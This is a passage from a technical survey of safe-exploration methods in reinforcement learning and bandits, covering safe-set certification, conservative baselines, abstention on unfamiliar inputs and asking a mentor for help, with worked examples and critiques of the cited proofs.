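SafeOpt can try any certified action at any time, but a rover has to drive to a place to measure it, and it could get stuck in a safe hollow if every way out is too steep. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) certifies a place only if the robot can also reach it and return safely. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends this to moves with random outcomes, such as a rover skidding on sand. The robot must then be able to get there and back without leaving the safe region, even if some moves go wrong.

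Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) reduce the computing time in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. Updating a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a rover with a small onboard computer. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, instead estimates the safety and reward of each cell on a map by averaging the measurements taken within a distance λ of it. A new measurement changes only a few running totals, so an update takes the same time however long the robot has been exploring.

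The estimate at a cell is off by at most

Lλ + a noise term,

with high probability. The noise term shrinks roughly like 1/√N after N nearby measurements. The first term doesn't shrink, because averaging over neighbouring cells blurs real differences between them.

The robot first explores to learn which cells are safe. It considers the certified cells next to an uncertified cell that might be safe, and drives to the one with the widest safety interval. If there are no such cells, it drives to the certified cell with the widest interval. This phase ends when every certified cell's interval is at most 2β̄ wide, where β̄ is the target accuracy. The robot then plans for reward and never leaves the certified region.

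Murali and colleagues limit the first phase to

D · |S| · N_β̄ moves,

where |S| is the number of cells, N_β̄ is the number of measurements that brings one cell's error down to β̄, and D is the longest trip between two certified cells. In the worst case, the robot must make all N_β̄ measurements at every cell and cross the whole region before each one. With the settings of their test on a 20 × 20 grid and a β̄ of 0.1, their formula gives an N_β̄ of about 100. If D is 38, the distance from corner to corner, the limit is about 1.5 million moves. Their comparison of running times covers only 50 to 300 iterations, so the bound says little about how long exploration takes in practice.

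The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the robot always heads for a cell whose interval is still wider than 2β̄. But the algorithm sends the robot to the edge whenever a cell beyond it might be safe, even if the intervals at the edge are already narrow and all the wide ones are in the interior. The robot could then keep measuring the edge and never finish. A small change would prevent this by sending the robot to the widest interval anywhere in the certified region once the intervals at the edge are narrow enough.

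### Stopping accuracy compared with δ

After exploration, the policy earns at most 2β̄/(1 − γ) less than the best policy in the safe region. This is because the robot plans with optimistic estimates of reward, each at most 2β̄ too high, and an error of 2β̄ in every round adds up to 2β̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2β̄/(1 − γ). With β̄ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. If rewards are at most 1, the largest possible total is 20, so the loss is at most 2% of that.

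The easily proved bound on the δ-policy's loss has the same form, L_r · δ/(1 − γ), where L_r is an upper limit on the slope of the reward function. With L_r = 1 and δ = 0.02, this bound is also 0.4. The value δ = 0.02 corresponds to β̄ = 0.01 because δ is the full width of an interval and β̄ is half the width.

However, δ limits the range of actions in which the threshold may lie, whereas β̄ limits the error in a measured quantity. In the threshold model, testing stops because the next test might drive the user away. The rover's next measurement inside the certified region is as safe as the previous ones, and the rover stops because more accuracy isn't worth the time.

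The error of 0.4 also leaves out any reward available in the untested strip, because the proof covers only policies that stay among the certified cells. If the publisher with the satisfaction survey stops at 0.58 and the reward equals the action, it earns 0.02 less per round than it would by playing θ. With γ = 0.95, that adds up to another 0.4 in discounted reward. If the strip were 0.2 wide, the loss would be 4.

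A learner that gives more weight to future rewards needs much more accurate estimates. To keep the error bound at 0.4 when γ rises from 0.95 to 0.99, β̄ must fall to a fifth, which takes roughly 25 times as many measurements. β̄ must also stay above Lλ. In Murali and colleagues' experiments, L is 0.08, λ is 1 and γ is 0.99, so β̄ must exceed 0.08 and the error bound exceeds 16, out of a possible 100 if rewards are at most 1. A β̄ of 0.01 would require a λ below 0.125, which is so small that each cell's estimate would use only measurements from that cell.

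The algorithm did much better than this guarantee. In a simulation on real Martian terrain, with slopes above 29° counting as unsafe, it had no violations and a mean reward of 0.98 per step. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes had one violation and a mean reward of 0.57. Exploration took 0.8 seconds of computing with the new algorithm and 10.7 with the earlier method. The paper also reports that the new algorithm certified 1,979 cells and the earlier method 674, but the first figure can't be right for the map described, which has 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe. The earlier method also used a rule that ends expansion as soon as the best plan leads into the interior, so one would expect it to certify fewer cells.

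### Falling back on a policy already known to be safe

Listing every safe state is impossible for a fast car with continuous speed and steering. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a complete policy that is safe but slow, which might come from a simulator or old driving data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy drive and switches to the safe one when necessary.

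Safety here means that the expected total cost of an episode, with later costs discounted, stays within a budget. Before each action, SOOPER adds up two amounts:

- the cost so far in this episode;
- a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the old policy.

The car adds what it has used of its budget to a pessimistic estimate of what it would use by taking the proposed action and then following the old, cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget, the car takes the action. Otherwise, the old policy chooses. Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has used 4. If a short cut followed by cautious driving is estimated to use 5 more, the sum is 9 and the car may take the short cut. If the next proposed action would bring the sum to 10.5, the old policy chooses instead. The estimate is pessimistic because it includes a penalty wherever the learned model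 of the car is uncertain.

The old policy plays a similar role to the safe action ℓ. In the threshold model, however, a learner stops learning about a user once it settles for ℓ. SOOPER improves its model with data from each episode, so it may need the old policy less in the next episode.

The new policy trains in simulations run on the learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the old policy would take over, and the new policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the old one would still collect. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover if it can safely collect more reward without one. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, because data from those situations can show that more behaviour is safe.

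Wendl and colleagues prove that the regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much could still be learned from data about the car's dynamics. Γ grows slowly with N if the dynamics are smooth. The proof splits the regret into two parts, which both shrink as the model's uncertainty falls. The first is the gap between the new policy and the best one for the simulated problem. An existing analysis applies here because the simulated problem has no separate constraint. The second comes from unnecessary takeovers by the old policy, which even the best safe policy would sometimes trigger because the cost estimates are too pessimistic. These takeovers become rarer as the model improves and the estimates fall towards the true costs.

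The average regret per episode goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which rules out rougher dynamics. The proof also assumes that, from every state, the old policy's cost is no higher than the best safe policy's, which is a strong assumption for a policy trained in an imperfect simulator.

In five simulated tasks where the old policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training and did at least as well as any other method that also stayed within the budget. SOOPER then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the old policy's reward and kept within the constraint.

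This guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's in one respect, because keeping the expected cost within the budget doesn't prevent the car from hitting a tyre in a particular run. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on individual states for future work.

### Staying close to a baseline

A company may be able to afford some bad rounds but not a long series of them. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a firm that wants to test new website designs but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. In each round, the learner chooses either a default or one of K alternatives. After every round, its total expected reward must be at least 1 − α times what the default alone would have earned so far, with α = 0.1 for this firm.

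The learner can build up a budget for experiments by playing the default. If the default earns μ₀ per round, each round of it adds αμ₀ to the budget, or 0.05 when μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. An alternative that earns 0.4 falls 0.05 short of the required 0.45 per round, so one default round is enough to allow one trial of it. An alternative that earns nothing needs nine default rounds per trial. Since the learner doesn't know what an alternative earns, it has to assume the lowest reward consistent with its data.

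Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the option that ordinary UCB would choose. It then calculates a lower bound on the budget after playing that option. If the bound is negative, it plays the default instead. For n rounds, the regret is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is now a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual regret of UCB, and the second is due to the constraint.

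The safety margin αμ₀ appears in the denominator because each default round adds αμ₀ to the budget. UCB soon stops playing poor options, so the total they can take out of the budget grows only like log n. The number of default rounds is therefore at most that total divided by αμ₀. Halving the margin doubles this limit, but if the default is nearly as good as the best option, each default round loses very little reward.

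A simpler approach is to play the default until the budget covers the most UCB could lose, then run UCB without restriction. The opening phase then grows like √n/(αμ₀), so the main term of the regret scales with 1/α, where α is the margin. A margin of 0.05 multiplies that term by 20.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) studies rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, and finds that the loss due to the constraint needn't grow with time. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) show that much of the loss in practice comes from estimating the budget too pessimistically. In their simulations, a version of Conservative UCB that could check the constraint exactly had almost the same regret as UCB with no constraint, while the normal version had much higher regret. A tighter estimate and a better choice among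 the safe options cut the normal version's regret by more than half in all 70 simulated problems.

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) derives a lower bound from the dilemma that a learner adds to its regret if it is wrongly pessimistic and breaks the constraint if it is wrongly optimistic.

Checking the constraint less often also helps. If a manager looks at the total only every few days, the learner can experiment in between and play the default before the next check. Garcelon and colleagues' bound loses its extra term when the checks are far enough apart. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses a stricter limit, under which the learner's total shortfall against the baseline can grow only logarithmically with time, whereas a 10% allowance would grow in proportion to time.

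These limits on totals don't protect individual users. A publisher could keep 90% of its visits while driving away some readers for good. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) therefore applies the constraint in every round, so good results in earlier rounds can't offset a bad choice. The learner starts with the baseline action and adds a small random change. If the baseline earns 0.5, α is 0.1 and the vector of unknown weights has length at most 1, the change can make up about 3% of the action without breaking the constraint, whatever its direction.

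These small changes gradually reveal which larger ones are safe. How long this takes depends on how far the best action's reward lies above the required level, which is the baseline's gap to the optimum plus the permitted shortfall. If the optimum earns 0.6, this distance is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The learner must estimate rewards accurately enough to be sure that the best action is safe. A smaller α reduces both the distance and the size of the permitted changes, so halving α makes the bound on the number of cautious rounds roughly four to sixteen times as large. That number still grows much more slowly than √T, where T is the total number of rounds, so the constraint adds little to the regret in the long run.

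Over shorter runs, respecting a baseline can noticeably increase regret. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) tests learners that find out only which of two items a user prefers. In one simulation, a learner constrained to respect the baseline had 1.39 times the regret of an unconstrained one, while always choosing the baseline item led to 3.5 times the constrained learner's regret. In another, the constrained learner had 2.69 times the regret of the unconstrained one, but the unconstrained learner on average fell short of the required reward for about the first 190 rounds.

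## Abstaining because uncertainty is large

The learner in the threshold model abstains once little uncertainty is left. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider a learner whose mistakes can do unlimited damage. They recommend that it instead abstain when a situation is very unlike those it knows, and experiment only when the situation is fairly familiar.

### A learner whose losses have no floor

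In each of T rounds, the learner observes an input x, a list of n numbers describing the situation. It then either abstains, which earns 0, or commits by following a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. For example, a delivery robot might drive as it learned to in training or stay parked. Each delivery earns a little, but one bad collision can lose more than the robot will ever earn from deliveries.

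The origin, where all n numbers are zero, represents training conditions, and committing there earns a positive reward. Liaw and Plaut measure how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from the origin, ‖x‖. They also assume that the expected reward from committing is Lipschitz, meaning it differs between two inputs by at most L times the distance between them.

This assumption limits the damage at any distance. With L = 1, committing can lose at most 3 at distance 3 and at most 1,000 at distance 1,000. In both cases it can gain at most 1. The assumption also lets the learner apply what it learns at one input to nearby inputs.

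The learner sees a noisy reward only when it commits, so it can't learn what committing would earn without taking some risk. Regret is the reward lost compared with a policy that knows the expected reward at every input and commits exactly when that reward is positive.

### Committing before looking

Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut show that this can be disastrous here. Suppose that committing earns 1 − L‖x‖ and that the average distance of an input from the origin is infinite. If the learner always commits in the first round, its expected regret is infinite:

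1. Abstaining would have earned 0, so the regret in the first round is at least L‖x₁‖ − 1.
2. The expected value of this is L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite.
3. Regret in later rounds is never negative, so it can't bring the total back down.

The average distance can be infinite even though every input is a finite distance away. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is an example. In its standard form, half of all inputs lie within 1 of the origin. Inputs within 1,000 contribute about 4.4 to the average distance, those within a million contribute about 8.8, and the total keeps growing without limit as the range widens. With L = 1, the first commit therefore does no harm half the time, but the rare distant inputs make the expected loss infinite.

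The learner has to check how far away the input is before committing. Waiting a fixed number of rounds doesn't help, and neither does committing in the first round with some fixed probability. If the average distance is finite, as with a normal distribution, committing in the first round without checking has finite expected regret, and the theorem doesn't apply.

### When every input is far away

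Caution doesn't help much if nothing is familiar. In Liaw and Plaut's second theorem, every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds, so in a run of 1,000 rounds every input is at distance 1,000. Suppose L = 1 and there are two possible worlds. Committing earns 1 everywhere in the good world but 1 − ‖x‖ in the bad one, which is −999 at this distance. Both worlds fit everything the learner knows about the origin.

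Until it first commits, the learner sees exactly the same things in both worlds, so the probability q that it ever commits is also the same in both. If it never commits, it loses 1,000 in the good world. If it commits even once, it loses at least 999 in the bad one. Its expected regret is therefore at least 1,000(1 − q) in the good world and at least 999q in the bad one. Whatever q is, one of these is at least about 500. For a run twice as long, it would be about 1,000, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. (The last line of the published proof multiplies by the smaller of two probabilities, which could be zero. The two probabilities add up to 1, so a weighted average gives the result without that step.)

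The theorem depends on the distance growing with the length of the run, T. If the inputs stayed at distance 1,000 for a million rounds, the learner could risk losing 999 on a test, because a good result could gain it almost a million. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, since a long enough run can make up for any finite loss.

Mistakes and excessive caution also trade off when each mistake carries only a fixed penalty. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a learner that predicts labels and may decline to answer. For any α between 0 and 1, some sequence of T inputs forces the learner to make on the order of T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) needless abstentions. With α = 1/2 and a million inputs, it makes about a thousand mistakes or a thousand needless abstentions, ignoring constant factors.

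### The trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm needs to know T, L and the amount of noise. It works as follows:

1. The learner draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the region into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. For each bin, it records the average reward from its commits so far. It adds one margin for noise and another for how much the reward can vary within the bin.
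4. If the sum is below zero, it abstains in that bin from then on. Otherwise it commits.

With one-dimensional inputs and 500,000 rounds, the radius is about 13.1, and there are about 2,080 bins, each 0.0126 wide.

Inside the trusted region, the learner is optimistic about every bin, much as a UCB algorithm would be. It is cautious only in how it chooses the radius. Safe-set methods such as SafeOpt certify an action before trying it, whereas this learner will commit on some inputs that turn out to be harmful. With L = 1, each such commit loses at most about 13, which is small compared with what the learner could earn over 500,000 rounds.

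The learner rules out terrible bins quickly. With a noise variance of 1, the margin for noise after k commits is about 10.3/√k. If the recorded average matches the true one, the learner needs two commits to rule out a bin with an average reward of −10, for a loss of about 20. Ruling out a bin at −1 takes about 110 commits, for a loss of about 110. Mildly harmful bins can therefore cause a larger total loss than terrible ones, provided enough inputs fall in them.

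The radius ln T doesn't depend on L or on the unit of distance. If the designer measured distance in metres instead of kilometres, the trusted region would be a thousand times smaller. The choice of scale therefore determines how cautious the learner is, and for some input distributions it also affects how fast regret grows with T.

### What caution costs

Leaving out constants, the expected regret is at most of order

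T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · ν̄(ln T),

where ν̄(R) is the chance that an input lies at distance R or more.

The first term covers commits inside the trusted region. If the bins have sides of length w, there are about 1/wⁿ of them, ignoring logarithms. The learner loses up to about 1/w ruling out each harmful bin, or about 1/w^(n+1) for all of them. It may never rule out bins with an average reward near zero, but it loses only about w per round there, or wT in total. The two losses are equal when w = T^(−1/(n+2)), which gives the first term.

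The second term covers inputs outside the region, where abstaining loses at most 1 per input. For the Cauchy distribution, about 4.8% of inputs lie beyond 13.1. If committing would always have earned 1, abstaining on them loses about 24,000 over 500,000 rounds. The share of inputs outside the region falls slowly as the region grows, and is still 2.3% for a trillion rounds. For a normal distribution with variance 5, 500,000 rounds will almost certainly include no inputs that far out.

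For any fixed distribution of inputs, both terms grow more slowly than T. But when the dimension n is large, the first term grows almost as fast as T because the number of bins rises so quickly. Ignoring logarithms, the first term for a million rounds is 10,000 in one dimension and 316,000 in ten.

The logarithms make this much worse. A learner that always abstains loses at most T, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. Ignoring constants, the first term falls below T at about 24 million rounds in one dimension, 10²⁰ in two dimensions, and 10³⁹⁰ in ten. A robot with a camera has far more than ten dimensions, so the theorem guarantees little for it unless a few numbers can describe how its surroundings differ from training.

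Liaw and Plaut think their algorithm could be improved. It treats each bin separately, although under the Lipschitz assumption a commit in one bin also gives information about its neighbours. If the learner found that a bin near the edge was safe, it could also extend the trusted region there.

### Four simulated cases

The simulations use one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds. Liaw and Plaut combined two input distributions, the normal and the Cauchy, with two reward functions, and ran each combination ten times. Under the first reward function, committing earns 1 for every input x, while under the second it earns 1 − |x|, so the learner should commit only within 1 of the origin. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard UCB algorithm that divides the inputs into bins but does not use distance.

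When committing always earned 1, both learning algorithms did well. With the reward 1 − |x| and normally distributed inputs, UCB still did well because very distant inputs were very rare. With Cauchy inputs it did extremely badly, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit.

With Cauchy inputs and the reward 1 − |x|, the best policy earns about 0.28 per round, or 140,000 over 500,000 rounds. In about half of such runs, the most distant input is more than 450,000 from the origin. Committing on that input alone loses more than three times what the best policy earns in the whole run.

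Liaw and Plaut found no other cautious algorithm that would allow a fair comparison. The simulations therefore show that caution can matter a great deal, but not that this algorithm is a particularly good way of being cautious.

### Asking instead of abstaining

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must act in every round and may ask a mentor to show what they would do. Any round can bring a catastrophe, meaning an irreparable error, and the agent never sees how likely it was. The total risk is what matters, because a risk of one in a million per round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds.

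The agent should avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor, while asking for advice in a shrinking share of rounds as the total number of rounds, T, grows. This is possible under the assumption that advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent does what the mentor would do in a situation at distance d from the present one, the risk of catastrophe changes by at most Ld, where L is a constant.

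That isn't enough by itself. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and the other carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Advice about one section reveals nothing about the rest. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has no advice for at least 9,000 sections, and guesses wrongly in about half of them. It then takes the risky action in about 450,000 rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it. In general, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows, there are cases where catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

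Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. Under this assumption, their algorithm's total extra risk and the share of rounds in which it asks a question both go to zero as T grows.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to an agent that also seeks reward. The agent's actions affect which situations it meets later, and nobody resets it after an error. The researchers explain that such an agent needs help or prior knowledge because, if one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, it can only guess which is which.

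Their agent learns to predict the mentor's action from questions it asks at random times. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether the mentor took the predicted action in an earlier situation that was within distance ε of the current one and that the agent had asked about because it was unfamiliar. If so, the agent acts, and otherwise it asks. The random questions limit how often the agent predicts wrongly. The distance check limits the harm from each wrong prediction to Lε, because the mentor chose the same action in a similar situation.

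In this version, harm means that the agent ends up in situations the mentor would not have reached. If the total harm over the run is at most ρ, the agent loses at most about ρ per round compared with the mentor. In n dimensions, the regret and the number of questions are both at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, this bound is about 32,000 in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten, so in ten dimensions the agent might ask in about half of all rounds.

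Regret is measured relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can be reckless too. The agent must also observe its situation fully and judge distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built, and say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

An agent that can't ask for help after training may still be able to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) analyses an agent that imitates an expert and stops when a selector, a test for unfamiliar states, rejects its current state. The bound on regret is the number of steps, times the largest possible loss, times the chance per step that the selector allows a wrong action. If an error can cause a loss of 1,000, that chance must be below one in a million to keep the bound below 0.1 over 100 steps.

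### Why both rules can be right

The rule for narrow intervals and the rule for unfamiliar inputs both compare the most a test could gain with what it could lose. The first three rows of the table use the running example with γ = 0.9, and the last two use Liaw and Plaut's model with L = 1 and no discounting. Gains and losses are relative to abstaining permanently.

| What the learner knows | Most a test could gain | Most it could lose | Better choice |
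|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in [0, 1], safe action 0 | 10 | 0 | Test |
| Threshold in [0.50, 0.52], users never leave | 0.2 | 0.5 | Abstain |
| Threshold in [0.50, 0.52], users leave at the first crossing | 0.2 | 5 | Abstain |
| First of 100 similar inputs at distance 2 | 100 | 2 per commit | Commit |
| A single input at distance 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Abstain |

The probability of each outcome matters too. In the second row, testing 0.51 succeeds half the time. Success adds 0.01 to every round, for a total of 0.1, while a refusal loses the 0.5 the learner would have earned in that round, so the test loses 0.2 on average. This is why Schmit and Johari's learner settles even if no user ever leaves. In the last row, even if a good outcome earns the full 1, the learner would have to be more than 99.9% sure of it to risk losing 1,000.

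Uncertainty has opposite effects in the two models because it limits the possible gain in the threshold model and the possible loss in Liaw and Plaut's. In the threshold model, a test can gain at most the width of the interval in each round, so there is little to gain once the interval is narrow. The possible loss depends on the safe action, which the learner already knows. With a new user, the safe action is 0, so there is nothing to lose. In Liaw and Plaut's model, a commit never earns more than 1, however unfamiliar the input, but the possible loss grows with distance.

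If crossings cost enough, a learner in the threshold model should also abstain when its uncertainty is large. Suppose users leave at the first crossing, and each crossing also costs the learner an amount C, perhaps in compensation. A short calculation, which is not in any of these papers, shows that the best action in every round of the running example is then (10 − C)/20 for C up to 10. This action falls from 0.5 when C is 0 to 0.25 when C is 5. If C is at least 10, the most any user could bring in, the learner should never test anything, even though the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 1.
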